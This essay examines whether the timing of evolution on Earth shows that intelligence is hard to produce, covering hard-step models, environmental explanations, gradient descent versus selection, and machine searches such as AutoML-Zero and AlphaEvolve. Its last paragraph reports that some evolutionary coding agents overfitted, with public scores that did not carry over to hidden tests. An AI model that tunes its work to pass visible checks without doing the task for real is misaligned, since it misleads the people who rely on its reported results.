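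Three or even seven hard steps would be unsurprising, but a hundred would almost always have left less time than we appear to have. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the limit on the number of hard steps is stricter if some steps involve a built-in delay or can happen in any order.

The best estimate of the number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first expected it to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. In that case about half the habitable time has passed, which fits one or two hard steps. Later climate models left only about a billion years, because a brighter Sun speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. If 1.1 billion years remain and that is the average gap between steps, the estimate is four steps.

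That estimate may need to come down. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses recent evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. In its simulations, carbon dioxide can stop falling and temporarily rise again, and land plants survive for up to another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. The average gap would then fit two or three hard steps, and if there were seven, the chance of finishing this early would fall to around 10%.

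The model therefore rules out one version of Hard Intelligence, in which luck sped up evolution at hundreds of points. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects could not have accelerated our evolution uniformly over the last few billion years. Between a few hard steps, evolution must have moved at its ordinary speed. But a single step with an expected wait of roughly 10^1010 years would make success as rare as 1 in 10^1000, and the timing of evolution on the lucky planet would still look normal.

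### Which steps might have been hard?

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) revised his count of hard steps after the climate estimates changed. He took the habitable period to be about 6 billion years and thought that four to eight hard steps were likely. Five fit best if life began on Earth, and six if it began on Mars, which he thought very plausible. The table compares his six candidates with the average dates for six hard steps spread over 6 billion years, starting 4.6 billion years ago.

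| Candidate step | Approximate date | Average date in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | more than 3.5 billion years ago | 3.7 billion years ago |
| Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen | 3.5 billion years ago | 2.9 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus | 1.8 to 2.5 billion years ago | 2.0 billion years ago |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion years ago | 1.2 billion years ago |
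| Large animals | 0.6 billion years ago | 0.3 billion years ago |
| Human civilisation | now | 0.5 billion years in the future |

The match is less impressive than it looks. Carter himself warned that individual dates could vary by at least as much as the average gap. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the published lists and picked out the five most popular candidates. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The gaps between five randomly timed steps would usually vary more, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion. One explanation is that researchers have used even spacing to choose candidates, so an evenly spaced list is weak evidence for the model.

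The origin of life is a doubtful candidate for a hard step because it happened so early. Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the last common ancestor of all living things existed about 4.2 billion years ago, perhaps 200 million years after the first oceans. In 2025, the astronomer David Kipping calculated that this date favours a fast origin of life over a slow one by about 13 to 1. The evidence is weaker if there were several hard steps, since they all had to fit into the same period. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the first would come within 200 million years about 17% of the time.

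### How unlikely was each step?

The usual method assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with up to four chosen transitions (the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and uses their dates to estimate how long each would take on average.

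To avoid assuming even an order of magnitude for how long each transition would take, they spread the probability evenly across the factors of ten between about five minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium might take to divide, and 10^19 years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that nobody observes a planet where the transitions took too long. The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has at least the stated chance of producing intelligence.

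| Transitions included | At least 1 in 100, before the dates | At least 1 in 100, after | At least 1 in 10^12, before | At least 1 in 10^12, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it always needs similar transitions. The dates are strong evidence against quick transitions, but they fit a long average wait and an extremely long one equally well. The probability of an extremely long wait therefore depends on the upper limit of 10^19 years. With three transitions, lowering the limit to about 40 billion years gives a 10% probability that intelligence has at least a one-in-ten chance of evolving. Lowering it to about 6 billion years raises that probability to 50%.

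Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such low limits unrealistic because a transition might require many independent features to come together by chance, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the expected wait. They compare this to a protein with 300 units, which has more than 10^285 possible shapes on a simple count. Real proteins fold within seconds because differences in energy guide them to the right shape. The paper points out that natural selection produced these easily folded proteins and could not have helped before life existed. But the example also shows that a simple count can greatly overstate the difficulty when something guides the search, which is more likely for later transitions such as intelligence.

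The upper limit set by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also excludes the Hard Intelligence scenario. Even if each of the four transitions had an expected wait of 10^19 years, about one planet in 3 × 10^38 would succeed. The analysis therefore supports the view that intelligence is rare, but it provides no evidence for odds anywhere near 1 in 10^1000. The result also depends on how one treats one's own existence as evidence, and they acknowledge that SIA would reverse it.

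Some discoveries would change the estimate without settling that dispute. A second, independent origin of a transition would rule out extremely long waits for it. Evidence that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would do the same for the origin of life. But finding eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years.

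Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, provide another test of the hard-step model. A typical one lasts about a trillion years, roughly 200 times Earth's habitable period. If its planets were as suitable for life as Earth, the chance of completing n hard steps there would be about 200^n times greater, or 40,000 times for two steps and 1.6 billion times for four. Most observers should then live around red dwarfs, yet we orbit the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If astronomers find that these planets are as suitable as Earth, that will be strong evidence against the model.

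### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter rejected a short average wait partly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily think of one. They propose that there were no hard steps and that each transition happened after the environment made it possible.

Oxygen is the main example. The atmosphere contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of Earth's history had passed. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need more than half of that level to live permanently, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Eukaryotes and animals need much less oxygen, but probably could not have evolved before the first rise.

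Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, descend from bacteria that an ancestor of plants absorbed more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately, about 90 to 140 million years ago, but until biologists discovered this, they had long thought that chloroplasts were the only case. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with about 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

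A transition can also prevent itself from happening again. New forms of life would have to compete with existing organisms, and the oxygen that organisms released destroyed the conditions in which life began. A transition may therefore appear only once in the record even if it was likely to happen.

Carter had anticipated the objection about oxygen. He argued in 2007 that living things caused oxygen levels to rise by releasing oxygen and burying carbon that would otherwise have recombined with it. The rise could therefore have been a hard step itself, or the result of one. Mills and colleagues think the rise was probably only a matter of time once cyanobacteria had evolved, but they accept that a geological version of the hard-step model would still be viable if the rise was not inevitable.

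Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last two transitions were impossible before oxygen levels rose. This made quick transitions more plausible, but they still found a more than 60% probability that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving. That result depends partly on the same broad starting assumptions, so it does not refute the environmental explanation.

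That explanation also does not fully account for Carter's coincidence, because there is no obvious reason for geology to take nearly as long as the Sun keeps Earth habitable. On many planets oxygen might rise too late or not at all, and nobody would be there to notice. Mills and colleagues say it is unclear whether Earth's environment changed at a fast, typical or slow pace. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-step model, but they propose a test. If there are no hard steps, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

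The environmental explanation helps the evolutionary argument about AI. Engineers do not have to wait for an atmosphere to change, so a delay of this kind is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to design.

### The split from chimpanzees

Engineers can also skip the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells, so the recent part of the evolutionary record is the most relevant. This is especially true of the steps beyond the intelligence of crows and octopuses, for which there is no convergent evolution to study. Shulman and Bostrom use the hard-step model to conclude that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

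The chance that a particular gap between hard steps is shorter than g is

1 − (1 − g/T)^n

With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap between steps is shorter than 6 million years is about 0.5%. Two hard steps since the human-chimpanzee split would have to be at least that close together, so it is very unlikely that there were two. There could still have been one, because a civilisation that has just evolved will always find that its last step was recent.

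Erdil goes further and argues that the whole transition from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step, since hard steps would be about 900 million years apart on average. Whether he is right depends on when the prerequisites for that step were in place, because that is when the wait for it began.

| What the step required | When the wait began | Chance of so short a gap if the step was hard |
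|---|---|---|
| An ape like our last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 million years ago | 0.5% |
| An early primate | 50 million years ago | 4.5% |
| An animal like the common ancestor of birds and mammals | 300 million years ago | 24% |
| An early animal with a nervous system | 600 million years ago | 44% |

If only an ape could have taken the step, Erdil's argument is strong. An easy step would almost certainly have happened within 6 million years, so the short gap favours an easy step over a hard one by about 180 to 1. If almost any animal with a nervous system could have taken it, the wait lasted about 600 million years and happened to end in our lineage, and the evidence favours an easy step by only about 2 to 1.

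Apes had large brains, complex social lives and hands that could make tools, and it is hard to see how an early worm could have developed language without first acquiring something similar. This supports a late start. But other lineages might have acquired a suitable combination of traits earlier, and the dates don't show which combinations would have worked. Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is weaker and safer than Erdil's because it does not depend on this question.

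### Setbacks

Both conclusions assume that evolution keeps every completed step, but an innovation can be lost if all the species that carry it die out. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added such setbacks to the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. They simulated six hard steps, each with an expected wait 1,000 times as long as the planet's habitable period, and let catastrophes return life to an earlier stage.

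They found that steps vulnerable to catastrophes happen quickly and close together on successful planets. Suppose a catastrophe strikes every 55 million years on average and undoes one step unless the next is already complete. The planets that succeed will mostly be those where the next step came within a few tens of millions of years, however improbable that is. The vulnerable steps must be completed before the next catastrophe, as well as before the planet stops being habitable.

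More complex life may also be more fragile, since a disaster could kill every large-brained animal without killing every animal. If so, hard steps would come closer together towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that several developments of the past 550 million years, such as the first land vertebrates, larger brains and language, could all have been hard steps. The steps would speed up even on a successful planet that had no such disasters, because the risk alone makes slow successes rare.

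This weakens the argument based on how little time has passed since humans split from chimpanzees. If populations of clever apes usually died out within a few million years, a hard step among them would have had to happen quickly or not at all. That would also make it less certain that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

Shulman and Bostrom considered setbacks and thought their effect would be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. A longer wait brings more risk, but it also gives hard steps more time to happen. That answer is convincing for innovations that many species share, such as nervous systems, which have survived every mass extinction, but less so for one that only a few small populations of apes carried.

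Even without any hard steps, catastrophes could also have delayed intelligence if they were frequent early on and later became rare. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall reject this explanation. Bursts of radiation from space would mainly have harmed life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear in the oceans. The fossil record also shows no series of growing brains cut short by disasters, although animals large enough to carry a human-sized brain have existed for hundreds of millions of years.

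### Dead ends

A design that evolves early can also block further progress. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on almost every planet with animals, but that only one kind in a thousand can scale up to human-level intelligence. Whichever kind appears first spreads across its planet and leaves no room for the others. Human-level intelligence would then be a thousand times rarer than otherwise, but on the planets where it evolved, every step would happen at the usual time.

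Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found a similar effect when a hard step competes with a dead end. On planets where intelligent life evolves, the step has to happen before the dead end does, so it happens quickly and looks easy.

This kind of dead end matters more for AI than a slow rise in oxygen or an unlikely first cell, because evolution would have needed luck in the design of the brain itself. The timing of evolution on Earth would be the same whether one nervous system in a thousand could scale up or one in 10^1000.

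## If evolution could do it, can engineers?

Even if evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers might still find it extremely difficult to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom warn that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, but that if that support were too strong, evolution would be irrelevant. The claim that engineers can match evolution therefore depends on how their search for intelligence compares with evolution's.

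### What engineers can leave out

Natural selection was not aiming at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which it wasted effort, if intelligence is the goal:

- Cells needed molecules that store and release energy, and evolving them may have used up a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. Computers run on electricity.
- Immune systems and parasites evolve against each other without end, so much selection goes into resisting disease.
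- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. An engineer can avoid repeating a failed change, and can also use the fact that similar changes tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck on a local peak. An engineer who notices this can try bolder changes for a while, or set intelligence tests that become harder in small steps.
- Natural selection tests an animal over its whole life, but an engineer could use shorter tests.

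*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes another way in which lifetimes are wasteful. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years would make about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. Engineers can instead keep a trained network and copy it.

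Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. The table shows the corrected totals for replaying evolution after each of these savings.

| Saving | Total with the simplest neuron models | Total with the most detailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 4 × 10^46 FLOP |
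| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 4 × 10^41 FLOP |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

A home computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s would perform 3 × 10^16 FLOP in about eight hours. At the other extreme, 4 × 10^46 FLOP is about 2 × 10^21 times researchers' estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. A list of evolution's inefficiencies therefore makes the engineering premise more plausible, but it can't show that engineers would have enough computing power to evolve intelligence on computers.

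### How much a search learns from each trial

It is easier to estimate how much engineers save by using gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, instead of natural selection. Natural selection responds only to how well a whole organism survives and reproduces. Gradient descent calculates how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error.

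Suppose a device has three dials, set 3 units too high, 1 unit too low and 2 units too high. The error is the sum of the squared distances, 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. If a mutation lowers the first dial by 1 unit, the error falls to 9 and selection keeps the change, but this trial provides no information about the other two dials. The gradient has a number for each dial, here 6, −2 and 4. Subtracting a quarter of each number from its dial halves all three distances, and the error falls to 3.5 in one step.

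With a million dials, the gradient has a million numbers, but calculating it takes only about as much work as measuring the error once, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). A searcher who sees only the total error would need a million extra trials to work out the same numbers by moving one dial at a time. Changing all the dials at random and keeping only improvements would take about 3.4 million trials to halve the overall distance, even if every mutation had the ideal size.

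Theorems show that this extra work is hard to avoid. On a broad class of bowl-shaped problems with d adjustable numbers, a method that uses gradients gets within ε of the best score in about 1/ε² steps. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that a method that has only noisy scores needs about d/ε² steps. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the extra factor of d remains, apart from logarithmic factors, even if every score is exact. For a million weights and ε = 0.01, that means roughly 10,000 steps with gradients and 10 billion trials without them. The result holds for the hardest problems in the class and for any method that uses only scores, including every kind of mutation and selection.

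But fitness landscapes are rarely simple bowls, and gradients exist only where performance changes smoothly with each setting. Performance doesn't change smoothly with edits to most programs or to the letters of a genome. Engineers get the full advantage of gradients when they adjust a network's weights, but someone first has to choose the network's design and learning rule.

Some experiments also suggest that mutation and selection are less wasteful than the worst case. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that if mutations are small enough, mutating a network's weights and selecting among the results changes the weights, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent, with added random noise.

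Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impossible. An evolution strategy makes randomly altered copies of a model, called offspring, and scores each one. It then updates the parent by a weighted average of the alterations:

change in weights = (α/N) × Σ Zᵢeᵢ

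N is the number of offspring, eᵢ is the alteration that produced offspring i, and Zᵢ is how far that offspring's score lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. The constant α sets the size of the step.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that 30 offspring per generation were enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the training, all 30 scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. The random changes were large enough to harm every copy, but changes that pointed in a useful direction did less harm. Averaging the changes preserves the useful part and cancels much of the rest. In the paper's simplified model, with d weights and N offspring, the random part of the update is about √(d/N) times as large as the useful part. For 7 billion weights, that is about 15,000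 times with 30 offspring and 84,000 times with one. Following only the best of the 30 offspring worked less well. Sexually reproducing populations average in a similar way, because a gene spreads according to how well its many carriers do.

These models had already learned a lot through gradient descent before the experiments began. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that weights that do well at particular tasks are packed closely around a trained model's weights, so even random changes often help. Starting from scratch is harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way, with up to 1,048,576 offspring per update, and found that they needed large populations.

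### What evolution had and engineers lack

Evolution tested every animal in full detail in a physical world that already existed, whereas engineers have to build or simulate a test environment. It also tested animals in parallel on a scale that no computer approaches, with about 10^19 insects alive at any time.

Evolution also didn't have to understand a design to improve it. Hannun suspects that intelligence is too complex to design by hand. If he's right, engineers who insist on understanding every part may fail, but engineers don't have to work that way. He notes that researchers who train neural networks usually don't know why one design is more accurate than another.

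Hannun also doubts that engineers will reliably avoid local peaks. Researchers follow trends and tend to refine existing models instead of trying unusual ones, so a whole field can get stuck. Some of evolution's apparent waste may also have been useful. Shulman and Bostrom list arms races between species as an inefficiency, but Hannun suggests they may be one reason organisms became more complex. An engineer who removed everything that looked wasteful might remove something necessary for intelligence.

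### Where biology is still ahead

The engineering premise needs outside evidence, and some of it comes from problems that both biology and engineers have solved. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines, and the animals did better on both distance per unit of energy and distance multiplied by mass per unit of energy. In 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, which reversed one of the results.

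| | Distance per kilojoule | Mass × distance per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100 to 600 km | 0.07 to 0.36 kg·m |
| Wandering albatross | 0.24 km | 1.4 to 3 kg·m |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 1.5 km | 112 kg·m |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.000002 km (2 millimetres) | 0.4 to 0.8 kg·m |

The butterfly still travels about 200 times as far as the drone on the same energy. The figures leave out the energy that the animals gain from air currents and the energy that the drone gains from sunlight, and AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak evidence. If adding one aircraft can change the winner, the result depends heavily on which examples someone thinks to include.

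The butterfly leads mainly because it weighs about half a gram. Engineers know how wings work, but they can't build a flying machine that small that carries its own fuel and flies as far. Photosynthesis is a harder case for the engineering premise. C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside leaves, evolved separately more than 60 times, so it was clearly not hard for evolution. Biologists have been trying to add it to rice since the 2000s but have not yet produced a crop that farmers can grow.

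In both cases the difficulty lies largely in making or modifying physical parts. Software avoids this difficulty because anyone can copy a working program exactly, with almost no effort. A more relevant weakness of engineered systems is that they learn less well from limited experience. A child learns to speak from perhaps tens of millions of words, while the largest language models train on trillions. Biology is ahead here in the learning process itself, so better materials would not close the gap.

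People find wheels easy to design, but Hannun reports that evolution is thought to have produced a wheel only once, in the rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. How easily something evolves is therefore an unreliable guide to how easily engineers can build it.

### What did evolution find?

The size of the engineers' task depends on what evolution found. If it found a fairly simple learning algorithm, and the brain learns the rest during life, engineers are looking for something small. If it found many specialised mechanisms, engineers may need to reproduce many of them.

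The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the simpler view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code an engineer writes to train a network, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. In this analogy, engineers write the code themselves, so they don't have to repeat evolution.

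Byrnes thinks automated search is best for programs that need little computing power but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. By contrast, learning algorithms may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they rest on a few general principles, such as the idea that things tend to be made of other things. He also observed that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, but in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that an automated search had found a learning rule that beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

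Byrnes argues that even if the algorithm is simple, a technological civilisation could take billions of years to appear, because a good learner also needs a large enough brain, suitable rewards and something worth learning. Early humans had little reason to share ideas without listeners, or to listen before others had ideas to share.

Pope gives culture an even larger role. He thinks our ancestors' abilities increased smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient, but this made little difference until people could pass on what they had learned. He calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives. On this view, the final step to human-level intelligence required little new brain design. But culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised by people and taught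 to sign learn many words but little or no grammar.

Some evidence also suggests that the brain is a general learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and that the ferrets learned to see with it. The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

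Other evidence favours specialised mechanisms. A foal can walk within hours of birth, before it has had much chance to learn. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Zador, who described the genomic bottleneck, thinks most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than clever learning. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells into more than 3,000 groups and found especially wide variety in the midbrain and hindbrain, which lie outside the cortex.

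The two sets of findings are compatible if the brain combines a general learner with innate machinery that directs it. Byrnes thinks that one system learns while another calculates the rewards, among many other jobs. If so, engineers could write the learner and supply their own rewards. They could leave out many of the second system's other jobs, since a computer doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or fear large spiders.

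It is still unclear how much innate guidance the learner needs. A newborn's interest in faces, for example, may direct its attention to the people it will later learn from. If much of this guidance is essential, engineers need to rediscover it or replace it with carefully chosen training data.

### Kosoy's two modules

Evolution could have needed extraordinary luck to produce the brain even if the brain's learning algorithm is simple, because a short program can be very hard to find. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes one way this could have happened. Her model divides intelligence into a hard module, H, which natural selection cannot reach through a series of small improvements, and an easy module, E, which it can improve in small steps.

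1. An early version of E evolves together with a crude substitute for H, which works only on a narrow range of problems.
2. On a very few planets, H appears by luck and replaces the substitute.
3. Natural selection then rapidly adapts E to work with H.

On the lucky planets, brains would improve steadily before and after the single jump. Fossils and comparisons between living animals might show only the steady improvement. Kosoy's model therefore contradicts the non-hardness premise while predicting much of the evidence people offer for it.

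Kosoy suspects that H exists because designing a general intelligence resembles the hardest search problems in complexity theory, whose difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program. If she is right, engineers could not find a replacement for H in a reasonable time. They would have to copy it from the human brain, and could improve only E.

One commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that a problem's difficulty can grow exponentially with its size and still be manageable at the size that matters, and she agreed. Another argued that engineers need only a program that works, not the shortest one. Kosoy later called her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

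The model also has some difficulty with dates. Kosoy places the jump in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee, and admits that it would be a problem for the model if some necessary part of E had evolved only shortly before. Her best candidate is hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago. If there were five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance of a gap this short is about 9%. That counts against the model, but not decisively. The jump could also have come much earlier, perhaps in the easily extended ancestral brain that Shulman considers possible.

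Even if H exists, engineers may be able to copy it without taking a brain apart. People use H to speak and write, so a network trained on enough of their speech and writing might learn to do much of what H does. Engineers could then solve a problem that was extremely hard for evolution, but only because evolution had already produced H.

### Where an artificial rerun could start

Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence on a computer has to decide how much of evolution's work to supply in advance. Hannun describes four starting points.

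| Starting point | What the designer supplies | What the search has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent evolution | Simple rules, like the physics of an artificial world | Self-copying organisms, heredity and everything after them |
| Meta-evolutionary algorithm | A first version of the genetic code, reproduction and fitness test | Better organisms, and better versions of these processes |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Fixed versions of the same processes | Better organisms or network designs |
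| Machine learning | A network design, a learning method and a goal | The weights |

An early start requires fewer assumptions, so the designer is less likely to rule out intelligence by mistake. But it requires far more computation, and intelligence that emerged in an unfamiliar form might be hard to recognise. Hannun proposes choosing the starting point S that minimises A(S) + T(S), where A measures how much the designer's assumptions narrow the search and T is the computing time.

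He applies a similar test to Earth's history, weighing the complexity of the most advanced organisms at each date against the time human intelligence then took to evolve. He finds the best balance at roughly the first large multicellular organisms, about 3.5 billion years after Earth formed. DNA, mutation and competition already existed by then but were still evolving, so he recommends a meta-evolutionary algorithm.

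This is a rough guide at best. Hannun drew the complexity curve from his own judgement, and the answer depends on how one converts complexity and time into the same units. Pope argues that the best known way to gain capability from a fixed amount of computation is to train one large model rather than millions of small ones with slightly different designs.

The starting point also determines how much of evolution's luck a rerun must repeat. Hannun cites the biochemist Nick Lane's argument that complex cells arose from an extremely unlikely merger of two simpler ones. Multicellular life, by contrast, evolved at least 25 times. A rerun that starts after the merger doesn't have to repeat that luck. Engineers lose little by skipping the merger, because Lane thinks it mattered for how cells obtain energy. A lucky brain module such as H would be much harder to skip. Engineers could start after it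 only if they already had a working copy. If they started before it, they would face the same odds evolution did.

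## What has machine search found so far?

AI research gives more direct evidence than evolution about how hard the search is, because people would be here to see the result whether or not their programs worked. Machine searches that start almost from nothing have so far found simple learning algorithms and programs that copy themselves. The broadest abilities have come from training neural networks on text that people wrote. The largest training runs with published estimates used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the usual estimate for evolution.

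### Learning algorithms from empty programs

Most automated searches in machine learning combine parts designed by experts. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to do without them. Its search built programs from 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers. The list contained no derivatives, so the search had to find its own way to calculate any gradients it used. Each program had three parts, which prepared the memory, labeled an example, and changed the memory after receiving the right answer. The largest programs had 87 instructions. For a program of that length, there are more than 10^130 ways to choose the operations alone.

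Real and colleagues sampled programs at random to find ones that fit a simple linear relationship. About 1 in 10 million was acceptable, even though they had fixed the number of instructions and removed unnecessary operations. On other simple tasks, good programs could be as rare as 1 in 10^12. A genetic algorithm was five times as efficient as random sampling on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. Real and colleagues attribute this to partial improvements, which the genetic algorithm can keep and build on.

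In the main experiment, 10,000 processor cores started with empty programs. Each core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and runs generally lasted five days. That comes to roughly 10^13 candidates, including duplicates and programs that the software abandoned early. The best program sorted small images into two classes with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network that people had designed. It used several techniques that researchers had already discovered, including adding noise to the inputs and combining weights from different stages of training.

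Separate runs sometimes found the same solution. Real and colleagues started 30 runs from a simple working network and allowed little training time. All 30 evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs that had more training time. This resembles convergent evolution and suggests that the solution is easy to reach from that starting point.

The result was still far behind the research at the time. Two-layer networks trained by gradient descent date from the 1980s, and the search could not express convolution, a standard technique for processing images.

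### Self-replicating programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues removed the goal as well. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, written in BFF, a tiny language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs chosen at random, ran the result and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, but nothing rewarded any particular behaviour. In 40% of runs, programs that copy themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

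Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Self-replicators took over about as often without random mutations, and only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds.

Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, found a simpler explanation. In *BFF*, they built a detector that recognises a self-replicator when it first appears, before it takes over, and compared the soup with plain random sampling.

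| Method | Programs tested per self-replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Self-replicators need interaction to spread through the soup, but random sampling finds them faster with well-chosen proportions of byte values. In the terms used earlier, finding one takes about 25 bits of luck when all byte values are equally likely, and about 17 with the best proportions.

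The difficulty also depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no self-replicators after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They also saw none emerge in a variant that has a 25-byte self-replicator, and there are about 10^60 strings of that length. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run.

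These experiments are evidence about how evolution might begin. Engineers who want intelligent software can skip this stage, and a program that copies itself may not be able to do anything else.

### Language models that propose the changes

A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model that has trained on existing code can suggest changes a programmer might try. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works this way. It repeats four steps:

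1. Take a program from a database, along with other successful programs for inspiration.
2. Ask a language model to improve it.
3. Run the new program and score it automatically.
4. Add the program and its score to the database.

AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of suggestions from a language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of suggestions to evolve at most 20 lines. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

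The user has to supply a starting program, which can be very crude, and usually the evaluator that scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Supplying these can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, in effect reshaping the fitness landscape by hand.

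*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, so the method does not depend on one company's models.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 steps. The language models mostly adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On programming contest problems, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30% of the time, meaning that their public scores did not carry over to hidden tests.

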